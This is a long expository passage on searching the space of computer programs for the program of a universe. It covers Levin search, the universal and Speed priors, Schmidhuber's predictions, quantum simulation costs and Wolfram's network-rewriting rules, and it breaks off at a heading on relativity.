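# Searching programs for worlds like ours: physics-based orderings compared with enumerating every computation

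## What it means to search programs for a world

A universe is computable if some computer program could produce its entire history. Nobody knows whether ours is computable. If it is, the list of all possible programs contains at least one that generates everything physicists have measured, and whoever found it would have a complete physical theory, including the starting conditions.

Someone looking for the program of a particular universe can run every program and examine the output, or can start with programs that resemble known physics. A *physics-based ordering* is any weighting or sequence that reaches programs resembling known physics sooner. Such an ordering is often sensible, but the theory of computation sets fairly exact limits on how much it can shorten the search, and on how much it can lengthen the search when the wanted world looks nothing like the known one. Most of those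 limits follow from a search method that Leonid Levin published in 1973.

### A universe as a program's output

*A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Schmidhuber, 1997) gives the simplest way to represent a universe as a program's output. Time advances in discrete steps, and a finite number of bits describes the state of the universe at each step. The program prints these states in order, separated by commas, starting with the big bang. A *world program* is a program whose run produces such a history. It runs on a *universal computer*, a machine that can run any program given to it as input, as a laptop with unlimited memory could.

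If the laws are deterministic, the program needs only the initial state and the rule that turns each state into the next. With quantum randomness, the equation that governs the wave function is short, but it doesn't determine the outcome of each measurement. A program for one particular history therefore has to contain those outcomes or compute them by some rule that physicists have not discovered.

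*A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2009) roughly estimates how long such a program would be. The standard model of particle physics plus gravity takes about a page to write down, including some twenty measured constants. Defining the symbols takes another page, and the underlying mathematics takes a third. Hutter guessed that a working program would take ten pages, or about 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits), and that the shortest equivalent program might need only a tenth of that (16,000 bits). Hutter called these numbers a quick rule of thumb, and they leave out the random outcomes and the likely inconsistencies between the theories. Still, they suggest that the program is tiny compared with the data it would account for.

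### Programs that never stop

Running the programs one after another does not work because some of them loop forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. If a searcher waits for each program to finish, the search gets stuck at the first infinite loop. Giving each program a fixed time limit avoids this, but may discard the right program before it prints anything.

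The way out is *dovetailing*: running all programs in interleaved slices, so that none that fails to stop blocks the others. In Schmidhuber's schedule the first program executes one instruction every second step, the second program takes every second one of the steps that remain, and so on down the list. Every instruction of every program gets its turn eventually. (The same schedule drives Schmidhuber's short program that computes all universes at once.)

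This schedule gives programs very unequal shares of the time. The fiftieth program on the list receives one step in $2^{50}$, or about one in a quadrillion. No schedule can divide time uniformly over infinitely many programs, because equal positive shares would add up to infinity, and if every share were zero, nothing would run. At most a thousand programs can each get a thousandth of the time or more. Similarly, for any positive share, however small, all programs beyond some length must get less than that. Any search that tries every program therefore gives some programs more weight than others, even if the searcher never considered how to weight them.

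The usual choice is to weight programs by length. Feed a universal computer random bits, as if by tossing a coin, and a particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. For these weights to add up to no more than 1, the machine must be able to tell where a program ends, so that no complete program is the beginning of another. The *universal prior* is the weighting of outputs that results. The probability of an output $s$ is the sum over all programs that produce it:

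$$P(s)=\sum_{p \text{ produces } s} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The universal prior gives shorter programs more weight, and an output's probability equals the weight of its shortest program, up to a constant factor. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction is based on this prior, though agents living inside some of the programs may be able to manipulate its forecasts.

A program's length depends on the programming language, but the *invariance theorem*, which Schmidhuber calls the compiler theorem, limits how much. For any two universal computers A and B, a fixed piece of code called a compiler makes B behave like A. If the compiler takes $c$ bits, anything with an $\ell$-bit program on A has a program of at most $\ell+c$ bits on B. Because $c$ depends only on the two machines, the probabilities they assign to any output differ by at most a constant factor.

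This theorem shows that the choice of language matters little for predicting a very long stream of data, because the constant becomes negligible as the stream grows. The choice still matters for a search, although people often cite the theorem as the reason it does not. A compiler of 700 bits changes the search time by a factor of up to $2^{700}$, and the theorem allows anyone to design a universal computer on which their favourite world has a one-bit program.

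### What the search costs

*Levin search* is dovetailing in which each program receives a share of time equal to its weight. The cost takes one line to derive. Suppose program $p$ has weight $w(p)$ and needs $t(p)$ steps to run and have its output checked. After $T$ steps of searching in total, $p$ has received $w(p)\,T$ of them. It is done when $w(p)\,T=t(p)$, so the search reaches its result at about

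$$T=\frac{t(p)}{w(p)}$$

which for length-based weights is $2^{\ell(p)}\,t(p)$.

A real computer does one thing at a time, so Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes the search in phases. Each phase sets a limit $T$ and tests every program $p$ for up to $w(p)\,T$ steps. If nothing works, $T$ doubles and the search starts again. Because the weights add up to at most 1, a phase takes at most $T$ steps. All the earlier phases together take fewer steps than the last one, so restarting less than doubles the work. A program $p$ that succeeds after $t(p)$ steps needs a limit of $t(p)/w(p)$, and the last limit is at most twice that. The total therefore stays under $4\,t(p)/w(p)$ steps, leaving aside the overhead of switching between programs.

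The bound holds for every program that produces the wanted result, so the program with the lowest bound determines the search time, and it need not be the shortest. If one program is 20 bits longer than another but runs more than about a million times faster, the search finishes it first. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, combines length and running time into a single quantity, the minimum of $\ell(p)+\log_2 t(p)$ over all suitable programs. This is the logarithm of the search time, excluding the time spent checking results.

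A random program can output anything, so the searcher has to check each result, a step that usually gets too little attention. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* notes that Levin search works well only if a fast test for the right answer exists. There is no obvious fast test for a world. The program has to run until the simulated history reaches something the searcher can compare with observation, which for our universe means about fourteen billion years of simulated time. The searcher also has to know where in that history to look.

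The factor $2^{\ell(p)}$ is $2^{16{,}000}$ by Hutter's most optimistic figure for known physics, and Schmidhuber remarks that constants beyond $2^{500}$ do not even make sense within this universe. Nobody is going to find the program of our universe by plain Levin search, so the formula is useful here only for comparing searches. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) raises the obvious improvement of not running all the short programs at every stage, but this requires some way to decide which ones to skip.

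### A world of 1,000 bits

Suppose the shortest plain program for an imaginary world has 1,000 bits, of which 700 state known physics and 300 hold everything else, such as the initial conditions and any laws still missing. The plain search has a bound of $2^{1000}\,t(p)$ steps, about $10^{301}$ times the program's running time.

If we build the 700 bits into the machine, so that every candidate program starts with them, only 300 bits remain to guess and the bound drops to $2^{300}\,t(p)$. Known physics has then cut the search by a factor of about $2^{700}$, or roughly $5\times10^{210}$. The running time $t(p)$ is unchanged, since the world takes as long to simulate as before. The search is still hopeless, because $2^{300}$ is about $2\times10^{90}$.

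Could a cleverer ordering save more than $2^{700}$ with 700 bits of physics? It could not, up to a constant. Suppose the rule that defines the ordering takes $k$ bits to write as a program, and it gives the wanted program $p$ the weight $w'(p)$. Standard coding methods assign short codes to heavily weighted items, so under that rule about $\log_2(1/w'(p))$ bits are enough to single out $p$. Put the $k$ bits of the rule in front of that code, add a fixed number $c$ of bits for the instructions that combine them, and the result is itself a plain program for the same world. But the shortest plain program has 1,000 bits. Hence

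$$k+\log_2\frac{1}{w'(p)}+c\;\ge\;1000$$

and the search factor $1/w'(p)$ cannot fall below $2^{1000-k-c}$. With $k=700$ that is $2^{300-c}$. The argument assumes that the rule consults nothing outside itself. If it also reads measurements of the wanted world, those measurements count as information supplied.

Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, proves a related "conservation law" for searches that learn about a candidate program only from a score, meaning how much of a target sequence the program reproduces. Levin search and evolutionary algorithms both belong to this class. In its main form the law reads

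$$K(\varphi,\psi)+\log_2(\text{search})\;\ge\;\frac{\log_2(d-1)}{\log_2 d}\,K(s)-O(\log N)$$

$K$ is the length of the shortest program for something, $s$ is the target sequence, and $N$ is its length. The pair $(\varphi,\psi)$ is the reformulation that encodes the searcher's prior knowledge, "search" is the number of candidates left to score in the worst case, and $d$ is the number of options for each open choice in the program. In Silva's system, $d = 54$ and the fraction is 0.995, so each bit of knowledge removes at most about one bit of search.

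The result holds only when the score is all-or-nothing and the target has a single generating program that is as complex as the space under search. It is also a worst case. The search can go much faster when the score gives partial credit that points towards the answer.

### Keeping a share for everything else

The 700 bits help only if the wanted world really uses known physics. What happens otherwise depends on how the searcher builds the ordering.

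A *hard restriction* gives zero weight to programs unlike known physics. The search time $t(p)/w(p)$ is then infinite, so the search never finds an excluded world, however short its program is.

A *mixed ordering* gives most of the search time to physics-like programs and a fixed share to all programs. If that share is 1/1,024, every program has at least 1/1,024 of the weight that the plain search would give it, so the mixed search takes at most 1,024 times as long as the plain one for any world, a penalty of 10 bits. For worlds that use known physics, the mixed search loses only the reserved time and runs about 0.1 per cent slower than the hard restriction.

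The table gives the bounds, as multiples of each world's own running time, for the 1,000-bit world above and for a second 1,000-bit world that contains no known physics.

| Search | World built on known physics | World without known physics |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, by length | $2^{1000}$ | $2^{1000}$ |
| Hard restriction | $2^{300}$ | never |
| Mixed, 1/1,024 reserved | about $2^{300}$ | at most $2^{1010}$ |

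Reserving a share for the plain search takes only a tenth of a per cent of the search time, so there seems little reason to choose the hard restriction instead. With unlimited time, an idealised searcher would eventually find unfamiliar worlds that the hard restriction would never reach. The practical benefit is much smaller, because the reserved share helps only a searcher who could feasibly run the plain search anyway, and a search slowed by a factor of $2^{1010}$ is of no practical use. If time is limited, the reserved share matters only when the unfamiliar world has a short program.

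The same arithmetic applies on a small scale in ordinary programming. Schmidhuber describes a planner who cannot decide between two standard ways of exploring a tree of options. Running both side by side, each at half speed, takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone.

### Why the code does not show the physics

The example so far assumes that someone can tell which programs resemble known physics. In general, nobody can do this by reading the code. Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation, rules this out for every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

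Suppose an algorithm could correctly determine, for any program, whether its history resembles known physics. Take an arbitrary program $a$ and build a new program that first runs $a$ without printing anything and then, if $a$ finishes, prints the history of a universe with familiar physics. The new program produces a physics-like history exactly when $a$ halts, so the algorithm's result for the new program would also determine whether $a$ halts. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program, so the supposed algorithm cannot exist.

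The theorem allows tests that miss some programs. A searcher can easily recognise programs written in a particular format, such as those that apply one local rule to every cell of a grid. But the searcher cannot recognise every program that behaves that way, because infinitely many different programs can produce the same behaviour.

### Where an ordering can act

That leaves four places where physics can affect the ordering: the programming language, weights learned from earlier searches, tests on partial runs, and a match to observed data.

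The language is the cleanest of these. If the machine has built-in commands for fields, particles or local interactions, every program that uses them gets shorter. The ordering follows from length alone, so nobody has to judge how the programs behave. A single bit at the start of each program can implement a mixed ordering, where the machine loads a physics library if the bit is 1 and starts empty if it is 0. Programs that have no use for physics are then one bit longer, which sets them back by a factor of two. However, the designer has to know beforehand which commands to include.

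A searcher can learn weights from experience by raising the weight of programs like the one that worked after each success. Schmidhuber warns that weights tuned to the first problem may slow the search on the next. To guard against that, his system spends half its time on programs that extend the most recent success and half on fresh ones. In his experiments, the system first learned to print some number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s, which took about 0.3 days on a personal computer. Within a few more days it found a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle and solved every case up to 30 disks. Along the way it discovered a program opening that rewrote the weights on whatever came next, which sped up the search by a factor of 1,000. This measured gain is equivalent to about 10 bits, compared with the 700 assumed in the imaginary example above.

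Tests on partial runs look at what a program has printed so far. A searcher might check whether influences in the early history spread at a limited speed, or whether some quantity stays constant, and give more time to programs that pass. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns a program's whole behaviour rather than a finite piece of it. But the result proves little, since a program may compute silently for a very long time before its universe begins, or print a million orderly states followed by noise. It is therefore safe to give less time to a program that fails, but dropping it altogether turns the test into a hard restriction that might exclude the right program.

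Matching observed data is the most powerful of the four, and how well it works depends on whether the searcher uses the data only to score guesses or also to work out parts of the program. Silva describes a family of programs in which each of $k$ loop steps has one open choice between two options, and the choices together encode a hidden binary number. The score is zero unless all $k$ choices are right. A searcher who uses only the score needs $(2^k+1)/2$ guesses on average, which for $k=40$ is about 550 billion. But the first term of the output contains information that the score discards, and the searcher can use it to compute the hidden number with a few arithmetic operations per choice.

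Silva's method for working out a program's internal wiring from its data runs quickly, but it misses almost all the sequences that a program of fixed structure can produce when enough of the wiring is open. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert), as most cryptographers believe, every fast method will miss some sequences in this way. His complete system, which combines inference with ordinary search, recovered programs for 2,383 of 3,914 integer sequences and cellular automata. Many of these targets are duplicates, and counting each distinct target once, the system recovered 606 of 2,095. A universe is much larger than any of these targets, so we can't infer from the success rate how well such a method would do on one.

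### The world and the place in it

Any observer sees only a minute part of a universe's enormous history. To compare a candidate world with observations, the searcher therefore needs a *location program*, which picks out one observer or piece of data within that world's history. The 1,000-bit example left out this step.

Hutter shows why a theory needs a location program with the example of a program that counts in binary, printing 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on without end. The program is only a few lines long, but its output contains every finite string of bits, including a complete record of our universe up to today at any resolution. It is worthless as a theory of physics because specifying where our universe is in the output takes as many bits as writing out the universe. Hutter therefore ranks theories by the combined length of the world program and the location program, among all pairs that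 reproduce the observations made so far.

For a sensible physical theory, the location part seems to need few bits. Hutter numbers all the stars that have ever existed, about $3\times10^{22}$ of them, and needs 75 bits to pick out the Sun. Choosing the Earth among eight planets takes 3 bits, and choosing one person among seven billion takes 33. The total of 111 bits covers only these index numbers, not the code needed to recognise a star or a person in a raw stream of physical states.

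The UDASSA proposal builds a theory of observers on the same split. Its name combines "universal distribution", another term for the universal prior, with "absolute self-selection assumption". Finney (2005) described the proposal in a mailing-list post, *UD + ASSA*. In it, every pattern of information has a measure, equal to the fraction of all possible input strings that make a universal computer print it. Moments of experience are such patterns, and people should expect to find themselves in moments of high measure. Finney strongly suspected that most of the measure of observers like us comes from two-part programs, in which one part creates a universe and the other selects the observer. A program that listed an observer's experiences directly would be far longer, because it would have to contain every detail of them.

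That last step is only a suspicion, because the shortest program for someone's experiences might not divide neatly into a world and a place. It might, for example, use some of the same bits to specify both.

If the split does hold, a physics-based ordering mainly shortens the first part. With Hutter's 111 bits for the location added to the imaginary world, the plain search has to find 1,111 bits, and the search that starts from known physics has to find 411. The factor of $2^{111}$ for the location is the same in both. The searcher could scan the whole history for a match instead of guessing the location, but there are about $2^{111}$ places to scan, so the work saved on guessing is added to the running time. Known physics does help with location in one respect, because "the third planet of this star" is a short description only in a language that already has a word for planets.

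## A program that computes every universe

In 1997 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss institute IDSIA, imagined a "Great Programmer" who writes a single program that runs all possible universes, including ours. The Great Programmer knows no physics and does not look for any particular universe, so the scheme is a good baseline for judging a physics-based ordering. In later papers Schmidhuber added a preference for fast programs and used it to derive predictions about our universe.

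### Why all universes take less code than one

Schmidhuber uses a counting argument to show that almost no history can be compressed by more than a few bits. There are $2^n$ possible histories of $n$ bits, but fewer than $2^{n-c}$ programs shorter than $n-c$ bits. So fewer than one history in $2^c$ has a program more than $c$ bits shorter than itself. For $c=20$, that is less than one in a million.

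A program that runs all programs needs only an interpreter for the programming language and a schedule, so its length doesn't depend on how large the universes become. Similarly, a few lines of code can list the beginning of every real number, although almost no real number has a finite description of its own.

This may save less for our universe, because the counting argument is about typical histories and ours is far from typical. Every electron appears to behave like every other, and dropped bread falls to the floor. A universe this regular may have a short program, and Hutter's optimistic estimate for the known laws was only 16,000 bits.

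The large saving in program length comes from quantum randomness. If the outcomes of quantum measurements are truly random, a program for our particular history has to list them, at about one bit for each fifty-fifty outcome, and the list grows for as long as the universe lasts. The program that runs everything needs no such list, because it also produces the histories in which the outcomes were different. Schmidhuber pointed out that this leads to something like Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome occurs in some branch of reality. In Schmidhuber's version, separate programs print histories that are identical for a while and then differ, so no world splits.

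### Which output is ours

The bits saved by using a shorter program are needed again to locate our universe in its output, as with Hutter's program that counts in binary. Schmidhuber gives a more extreme example in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). The number $\Omega$ is the probability that a program made of random bits eventually halts. No ordinary program can print the digits of $\Omega$ and nothing else, because the first $n$ digits would be enough to work out which programs of up to $n$ bits halt. A program that runs every program does print those $n$ digits within roughly $n2^n$ steps, but only because it prints every string of $n$ digits, and there is no fast way to tell which one is right.

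Schmidhuber applies Bayes' theorem to the question of which universe you live in. If all you know is that this universe contains you, the probability that it is a particular such universe $x$ is proportional to the prior probability $P(x)$. Running every program does not supply this prior, so this alone gives no predictions. Schmidhuber therefore treats each choice of prior as a separate theory of everything. In 1997 he used the universal prior, which favours short programs. He later chose a prior based on the fastest way to run all the programs.

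### The fast method, phase by phase

The 1997 schedule, in which each program gets half as many steps as the one before it, is already much faster than listing all strings in order of length. Listing takes about $n2^n$ steps to reach a string of $n$ ones, while the schedule takes a number of steps proportional to $n$.

However, the constant of proportionality can be extreme. If the list contains all bit strings in order of length, any 20-bit program comes after more than a million others, so it receives less than one step in $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$.

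Schmidhuber's improved method, FAST, gives the same program about one step in $2^{20}$. FAST is Levin search without the test for success. In phase $i$, it runs every program $p$ of at most $i$ bits from its beginning for $2^{i-\ell(p)}$ steps, where $\ell(p)$ is the program's length. Suppose there are three programs, A, B and C. A has 2 bits and loops forever without printing anything. B and C both print the opening of the same universe, but B has 3 bits and needs 64 steps, while C has 5 bits and needs 8 steps.

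| Phase | Steps for A (2 bits) | Steps for B (3 bits) | Steps for C (5 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | not yet run | not yet run |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | not yet run |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 64 | 32 | 8 (prints the opening) |
| 9 | 128 | 64 (prints the opening) | 16 |

The longer program gets there first, in phase 8, because its speed more than makes up for its two extra bits. A keeps using time but cannot stall the other two.

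If no program is the beginning of another, phase $i$ takes at most $2^i$ steps in total. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, count every bit string as a separate candidate and get $i2^i$ steps instead. The difference hardly matters here, since even in phase 1,000 it is a factor of 1,000, or about 10 bits.

If a universe's fastest program has $\ell$ bits and prints the first $n$ bits of its history in $f(n)$ steps, then FAST prints them within $2^{\ell+2}f(n)$ steps, by the same arithmetic as for Levin search. For C the factor is $2^7$, or 128, however long the history is. So FAST computes each universe as quickly as that universe's own fastest program, up to a constant factor, even though it runs all the others at the same time.

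For a program of 16,000 bits the constant is $2^{16{,}002}$, which Schmidhuber calls "possibly huge". A physics-based ordering can reduce this constant by placing the right program earlier, but it can't reduce $f(n)$, the time the world takes to compute.

### The Speed Prior

Each phase of FAST takes roughly twice as long as the one before. Schmidhuber reasoned that whoever computes our universe must have limited resources, so a phase that takes twice as long should be half as probable. He postulated that everything the fastest method cannot compute within time $t$ has a total prior probability inversely proportional to $t$. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) changed this to "at most inversely proportional". All the universes that need more than a million steps would then share about a millionth of the probability, or less.

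The *Speed Prior* follows from this postulate:

$$S(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}2^{-i}\sum_{p\,\to_i\,x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $p\to_i x$ means that during phase $i$, program $p$ prints an output beginning with $x$. The formula is a *runtime penalty*, which lowers the weight of programs that take longer to produce their output.

You can draw a universe from this prior with a coin and a universal computer. First, you toss the coin until it lands heads. If that takes $i$ tosses, the computer gets a budget of $2^i$ steps. Whenever the computer needs another bit of program, you toss the coin for the bit and halve the budget. The run ends when the budget runs out.

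Filan and colleagues showed that, up to a constant factor, the Speed Prior is a sum over programs of

$$\frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the time $p$ takes to print $x$. The length counts twice: long programs have less weight to begin with, and they also finish in later phases. In the example, B contributes 1/2,048 to the Speed Prior and C contributes 1/4,096. So B counts for more, even though FAST finishes C first.

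Filan and colleagues also proposed a variant that counts length once, with weight $2^{-\ell(p)}/t(p,x)$. This gives B 1/512 and C 1/256, matching the order in which FAST finishes them. The postulate's bound is easy to prove for this variant. If no program prints a string within $t$ steps, every program for that string has a weight below $2^{-\ell(p)}/t$. The terms $2^{-\ell(p)}$ add up to at most 1, so all such strings together get at most $1/t$.

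Unlike the universal prior, the Speed Prior is computable, although the known method takes time exponential in the length of the data in the worst case. It does best on deterministic sequences that some program prints in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length). Filan and colleagues proved that a predictor based on the Speed Prior makes only logarithmically many errors on such sequences. They found no useful guarantee for sequences with real randomness, and they suspect that none exists for Schmidhuber's version. The lack of a guarantee is a problem for a theory of our universe, unless the apparent randomness of quantum physics is an illusion.

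### Four predictions

Schmidhuber thinks it is an illusion. In 2003 he assumed that a deterministic program computes our universe and that the Speed Prior, or something close to it, governs which program. He drew four conclusions:

1. The universe will not get many times older than it is now. The probability that it lasts $2^n$ times longer than it has so far is at most $2^{-n}$.
2. Anything that looks random comes from a fast pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output merely appears random.
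3. Large-scale quantum computation will not work well.
4. Algorithms that depend on truly random input from their environment will not scale well in practice.

According to the first prediction, the universe has less than one chance in a thousand of reaching an age of about 14 trillion years. The prediction assumes that later moments take about as much computation as earlier ones, and Schmidhuber concedes that nobody can verify it.

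The coin procedure shows where the second one comes from. Every random bit that a world uses halves the remaining budget, so all the worlds that use $n$ random bits have a combined probability of only about $2^{-n}$. The universal prior does not penalise them as a group, because there are $2^n$ ways to choose the bits and each choice multiplies the probability by $2^{-n}$. A preference for short programs therefore allows true randomness, and only the runtime penalty makes it improbable.

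If Schmidhuber is right, the moments at which widely separated neutrons decay follow a common hidden pattern, and so do the measured spins of entangled particles. There is no evidence of either. In 2003 he suggested that this was mainly because few people had looked. Statistical tests would not settle the question, because a good pseudorandom generator passes them. The second billion binary digits of $\pi$, for example, look random, but a very short program computes them. He accepted that the prediction is "verifiable but not necessarily falsifiable" by any date fixed in advance.

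Physics restricts what such a generator could be like. Experiments on entangled particles violate Bell's inequality, which rules out hidden mechanisms that act only locally, as long as the experimenters' choices of what to measure are independent of the mechanism. Schmidhuber allows for this by suggesting that the pattern may be nonlocal.

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) has a result that bears on how long to keep searching. If data come from the Speed Prior, a longer search has approximately zero probability of finding a better compression, because a fast program would have turned up already. No one has run such a search on neutron decays, but if a long one found nothing, Schmidhuber's own prior would give little reason to continue.

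The postulate is the weakest part of the argument. In the 1997 paper the Great Programmer "does not worry about computation time", but three years later Schmidhuber assumes that the Programmer's computing resources are limited. He justifies the change by arguing that a programmer with finite resources would choose FAST and would be less likely to run searches that need a lot of computation. This is a reasonable guess about programmers, but it is unknown whether it applies to whatever computes our universe, if anything does. All four predictions depend on it.

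### A quantum world on a classical machine

The third prediction puts the runtime penalty in conflict with well-tested physics. Quantum theory describes $n$ two-state particles, or qubits, with up to $2^n$ numbers, one for each combination of states. For 300 qubits, that is about $2\times10^{90}$. Some quantum systems are easy to simulate, but the known classical methods for simulating arbitrary ones take time that grows exponentially with $n$.

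Time is a bigger obstacle than memory. Catt and Hutter (2020), in *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, report a theorem that a classical computer can reproduce any efficient quantum computation with a polynomial amount of memory. It can add up the contributions to the result one at a time instead of storing them all. This method still takes exponential time, and the Speed Prior penalises long running times.

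FAST reaches the result of a program $p$ with running time $t$ in the phase numbered roughly $\ell(p)+\log_2 t$, so doubling the running time delays the result as much as adding one bit to the program's length. If each step of a simulation of 300 entangled qubits takes $2^{300}$ operations, the delay is equivalent to at least 300 extra bits. If a program had to simulate some $10^{80}$ particles in the same way, the delay would be equivalent to about $10^{80}$ bits, compared with 16,000 for the laws. FAST would still produce our universe as quickly as its fastest classical program allows, but that program might be extremely slow.

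Schmidhuber avoids the problem by denying that nature performs all this computation. He argued that a large quantum computer would need exponentially growing resources in interfering "parallel universes", which a universe drawn from the Speed Prior does not have. The resulting prediction, that large quantum computers will not work, is the easiest of his four to test. In December 2024 Google reported that errors on its 105-qubit Willow chip became rarer as it spread each unit of protected information over more qubits, which is necessary for quantum computers to scale up. Willow is far too small to refute the prediction, but the result does not support it.

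### Cheap simulation or a quantum machine

Someone who wants to keep the runtime penalty and also believes in quantum computers could hope that classical computers can do quantum computation efficiently. Formally, this would mean BQP = BPP. BQP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error, and BPP is the corresponding class for a classical computer with access to random bits.

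No one knows whether the two classes are equal. Catt and Hutter credit Bernstein and Vazirani (1997) with a proof that the classes differ, but that proof applies only to machines with access to a black box called an oracle. A proof that holds without an oracle would also show that some problems solvable with polynomial memory are not solvable in polynomial time, which no one has proved.

Tamsin Leake's blog post *Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?* argues that our existence is evidence that BQP=BPP. Leake's example is a simulation whose computer works out the billionth digit of $\pi$, then continues at normal speed if the digit is even and runs a trillion times slower if it is odd. Under a prior that gives less weight to later steps of computation, finding yourself alive in this simulation is some evidence that the digit is even. Leake applies the same reasoning to physics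 and concludes that, because we observe quantum phenomena, a classical computer can probably simulate them quickly.

Leake also takes our existence as evidence against many-worlds. If a machine computed every branch separately and the number of branches doubled at each step, it would reach step $N$ only after about $2^N$ units of computing time. Friends objected that the $2^N$ copies of each observer would make up for the small weight of each copy. Leake replied that they would not make up for the delay. Even BQP = BPP would not solve this, because a classical machine could then sample outcomes with the right frequencies but not list every branch. Leake therefore expects some mechanism that limits the number of histories, and mentions pilot wave theory, which has a single history but gives up locality.

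Leake uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules, to answer the suggestion that we live in a world with exponentially little weight. A program in the Game of Life could generate every possible brain state by brute force, and some would match ours. That would also take exponential time, so we would have about as much reason to think we are one of those accidental brains as to think we live in such a world. One commenter worries that the runtime penalty leads to a similar conclusion anyway, because it favours worlds that compute your brain in detail and approximate everything else.

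The argument also works in reverse. Most complexity theorists believe that BQP and BPP differ, partly because equality would imply a fast classical method for factoring large numbers, which decades of effort have not produced. Anyone who shares that belief can treat quantum phenomena as evidence against a runtime penalty measured on a classical machine. This inference seems better, since there is much more evidence about factoring than about how a Great Programmer would work.

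The search could instead run on a quantum machine. The commenter who worries about accidental brains also argues that classical Turing machines reflect how people picture computation rather than its simplest form. For example, Turing machines are not generally reversible, though the microscopic laws of physics are. Universal quantum Turing machines exist in theory, and Catt and Hutter report that Müller (2008) proved a version of the invariance theorem for them. QACI, a proposal for locating our world among all computations, also uses a quantum Turing machine.

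The invariance theorem covers the length of programs but not their running time. Schmidhuber remarked that the Great Programmer's machine could differ from ours without essentially changing the prior. Classical universal machines can simulate one another with only polynomial slowdown, but nobody knows how to simulate a quantum machine on a classical one that efficiently. Under a runtime penalty, the choice between a classical and a quantum machine could therefore move our universe by an astronomical number of phases. Choosing the quantum machine because our world looks quantum already makes the ordering physics-based, though only mildly, since a quantum machine adds only modest overhead to programs for worlds without quantum effects.

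A quantum computer helps much less with guessing the program. Catt and Hutter studied a simplified Speed Prior that considers only programs as long as the data, $n$ bits. Calculating it takes on the order of $n^4 2^n$ steps on a classical computer and $n^4 2^{n/2}$ with their quantum algorithm. They suspect that no quantum algorithm is exponentially faster, but could not prove it. A similar saving would cut the $2^{1000}$ guesses for the imaginary 1,000-bit world to about $2^{500}$. A classical search that starts from 700 bits of known physics needs only $2^{300}$.

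## Wolfram's search for the rule of our universe

Schmidhuber's program would compute our universe along with all the others, but nobody would know which output was ours. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who founded the software company behind Mathematica, proposed a search that would identify our universe. He guessed that a very simple rule generates it, and thought the only realistic way to find the rule was to write simple rules in some standard form and try large numbers of them.

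The plan depends on the rule being short. In *My Hobby* (2007), Wolfram wondered whether the rule would take a million lines of Mathematica code, a thousand, or three. He thought it would be embarrassing if existing computers could find it and nobody had looked.

### Rules for rewriting a network

Wolfram is best known for his work on cellular automata, grids of cells in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. He suspected that they were unsuitable for the search for our universe's rule because the grid already contains a rigid notion of space. His candidate universes are instead networks of points that have connections but no positions. He expects space to emerge when the network gets large, much as a smooth liquid emerges from molecules.

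Wolfram, in *Finally We May Have a Path to the Fundamental Theory of Physics* (2020), gives a later form of the rules. A universe is a list of relations between abstract elements, such as {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4}, {2,4}. One of his example rules is

$$\{x,y\},\{x,z\}\;\to\;\{x,z\},\{x,w\},\{y,w\},\{z,w\}$$

The rule replaces two pairs that begin with the same element with the four pairs on the right, where $w$ is a new element. In the list above, {2,3} and {2,4} both begin with 2. Replacing them gives {1,2}, {3,4}, {2,4}, {2,5}, {3,5}, {4,5}. Each replacement adds one element and two pairs, so the network keeps growing. After 14 rounds, Wolfram's example has 6,704 elements and a complicated but definite shape.

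We can estimate the number of such rules because only the pattern of repeated letters matters. Ignoring the order of the relations, about 100,000 rules replace two pairs with four, and more than 100 million replace two triples with three, another form that Wolfram uses. Doubling the size of the triple rules, so that they replace four triples with six, gives about $5\times10^{19}$ rules. A computer that tested a million of these per second would need one and a half million years to test them all. Plain enumeration can therefore cover rules of perhaps 50 or 60 bits, whereas Hutter optimistically estimated 16,000 bits for the laws that physicists already know.

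### Worlds that fail early

The searcher runs each rule and looks at the result. Wolfram expected the vast majority of rules to produce unworkable universes, with no reasonable notion of space or time. In *My Hobby* he writes that some of these are easy to spot because they disappear after a tiny amount of time or develop an exponential kind of space in which nothing can ever interact with anything else.

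We can identify the exponential kind of network by measuring its dimension. In ordinary space of $d$ dimensions, the volume of a ball of radius $r$ grows as $r^d$. In a network, the equivalent of volume is the number of elements within $r$ connections of a starting point. Doubling $r$ should multiply this number by about $2^d$, so two counts are enough to estimate $d$. Here are the counts for two regular grids and for a tree in which every element has three connections and no path loops back.

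| Network | Elements within 10 steps | Elements within 20 steps | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 221 | 841 | 1.9 |
| Cubic grid | 1,561 | 11,521 | 2.9 |
| Tree | 3,070 | 3,145,726 | 10 |

The estimates for the grids approach 2 and 3 as the radius grows. The estimate for the tree doubles every time the radius doubles, so the tree has no finite dimension. It has so much room that two things wandering through it are unlikely ever to meet.

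Wolfram measured a dimension of about 2.7 for the example rule above. Another of his rules settles to 2, and one produces a fractal of dimension 1.58. He presumes that the 2.7-dimensional rule isn't the rule of our universe, but he doesn't know what its dimension would be after $10^{100}$ steps. A searcher who permanently rejected it after a short run would risk discarding the right rule, even though dimension is a sound test.

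### How relativity is supposed to follow

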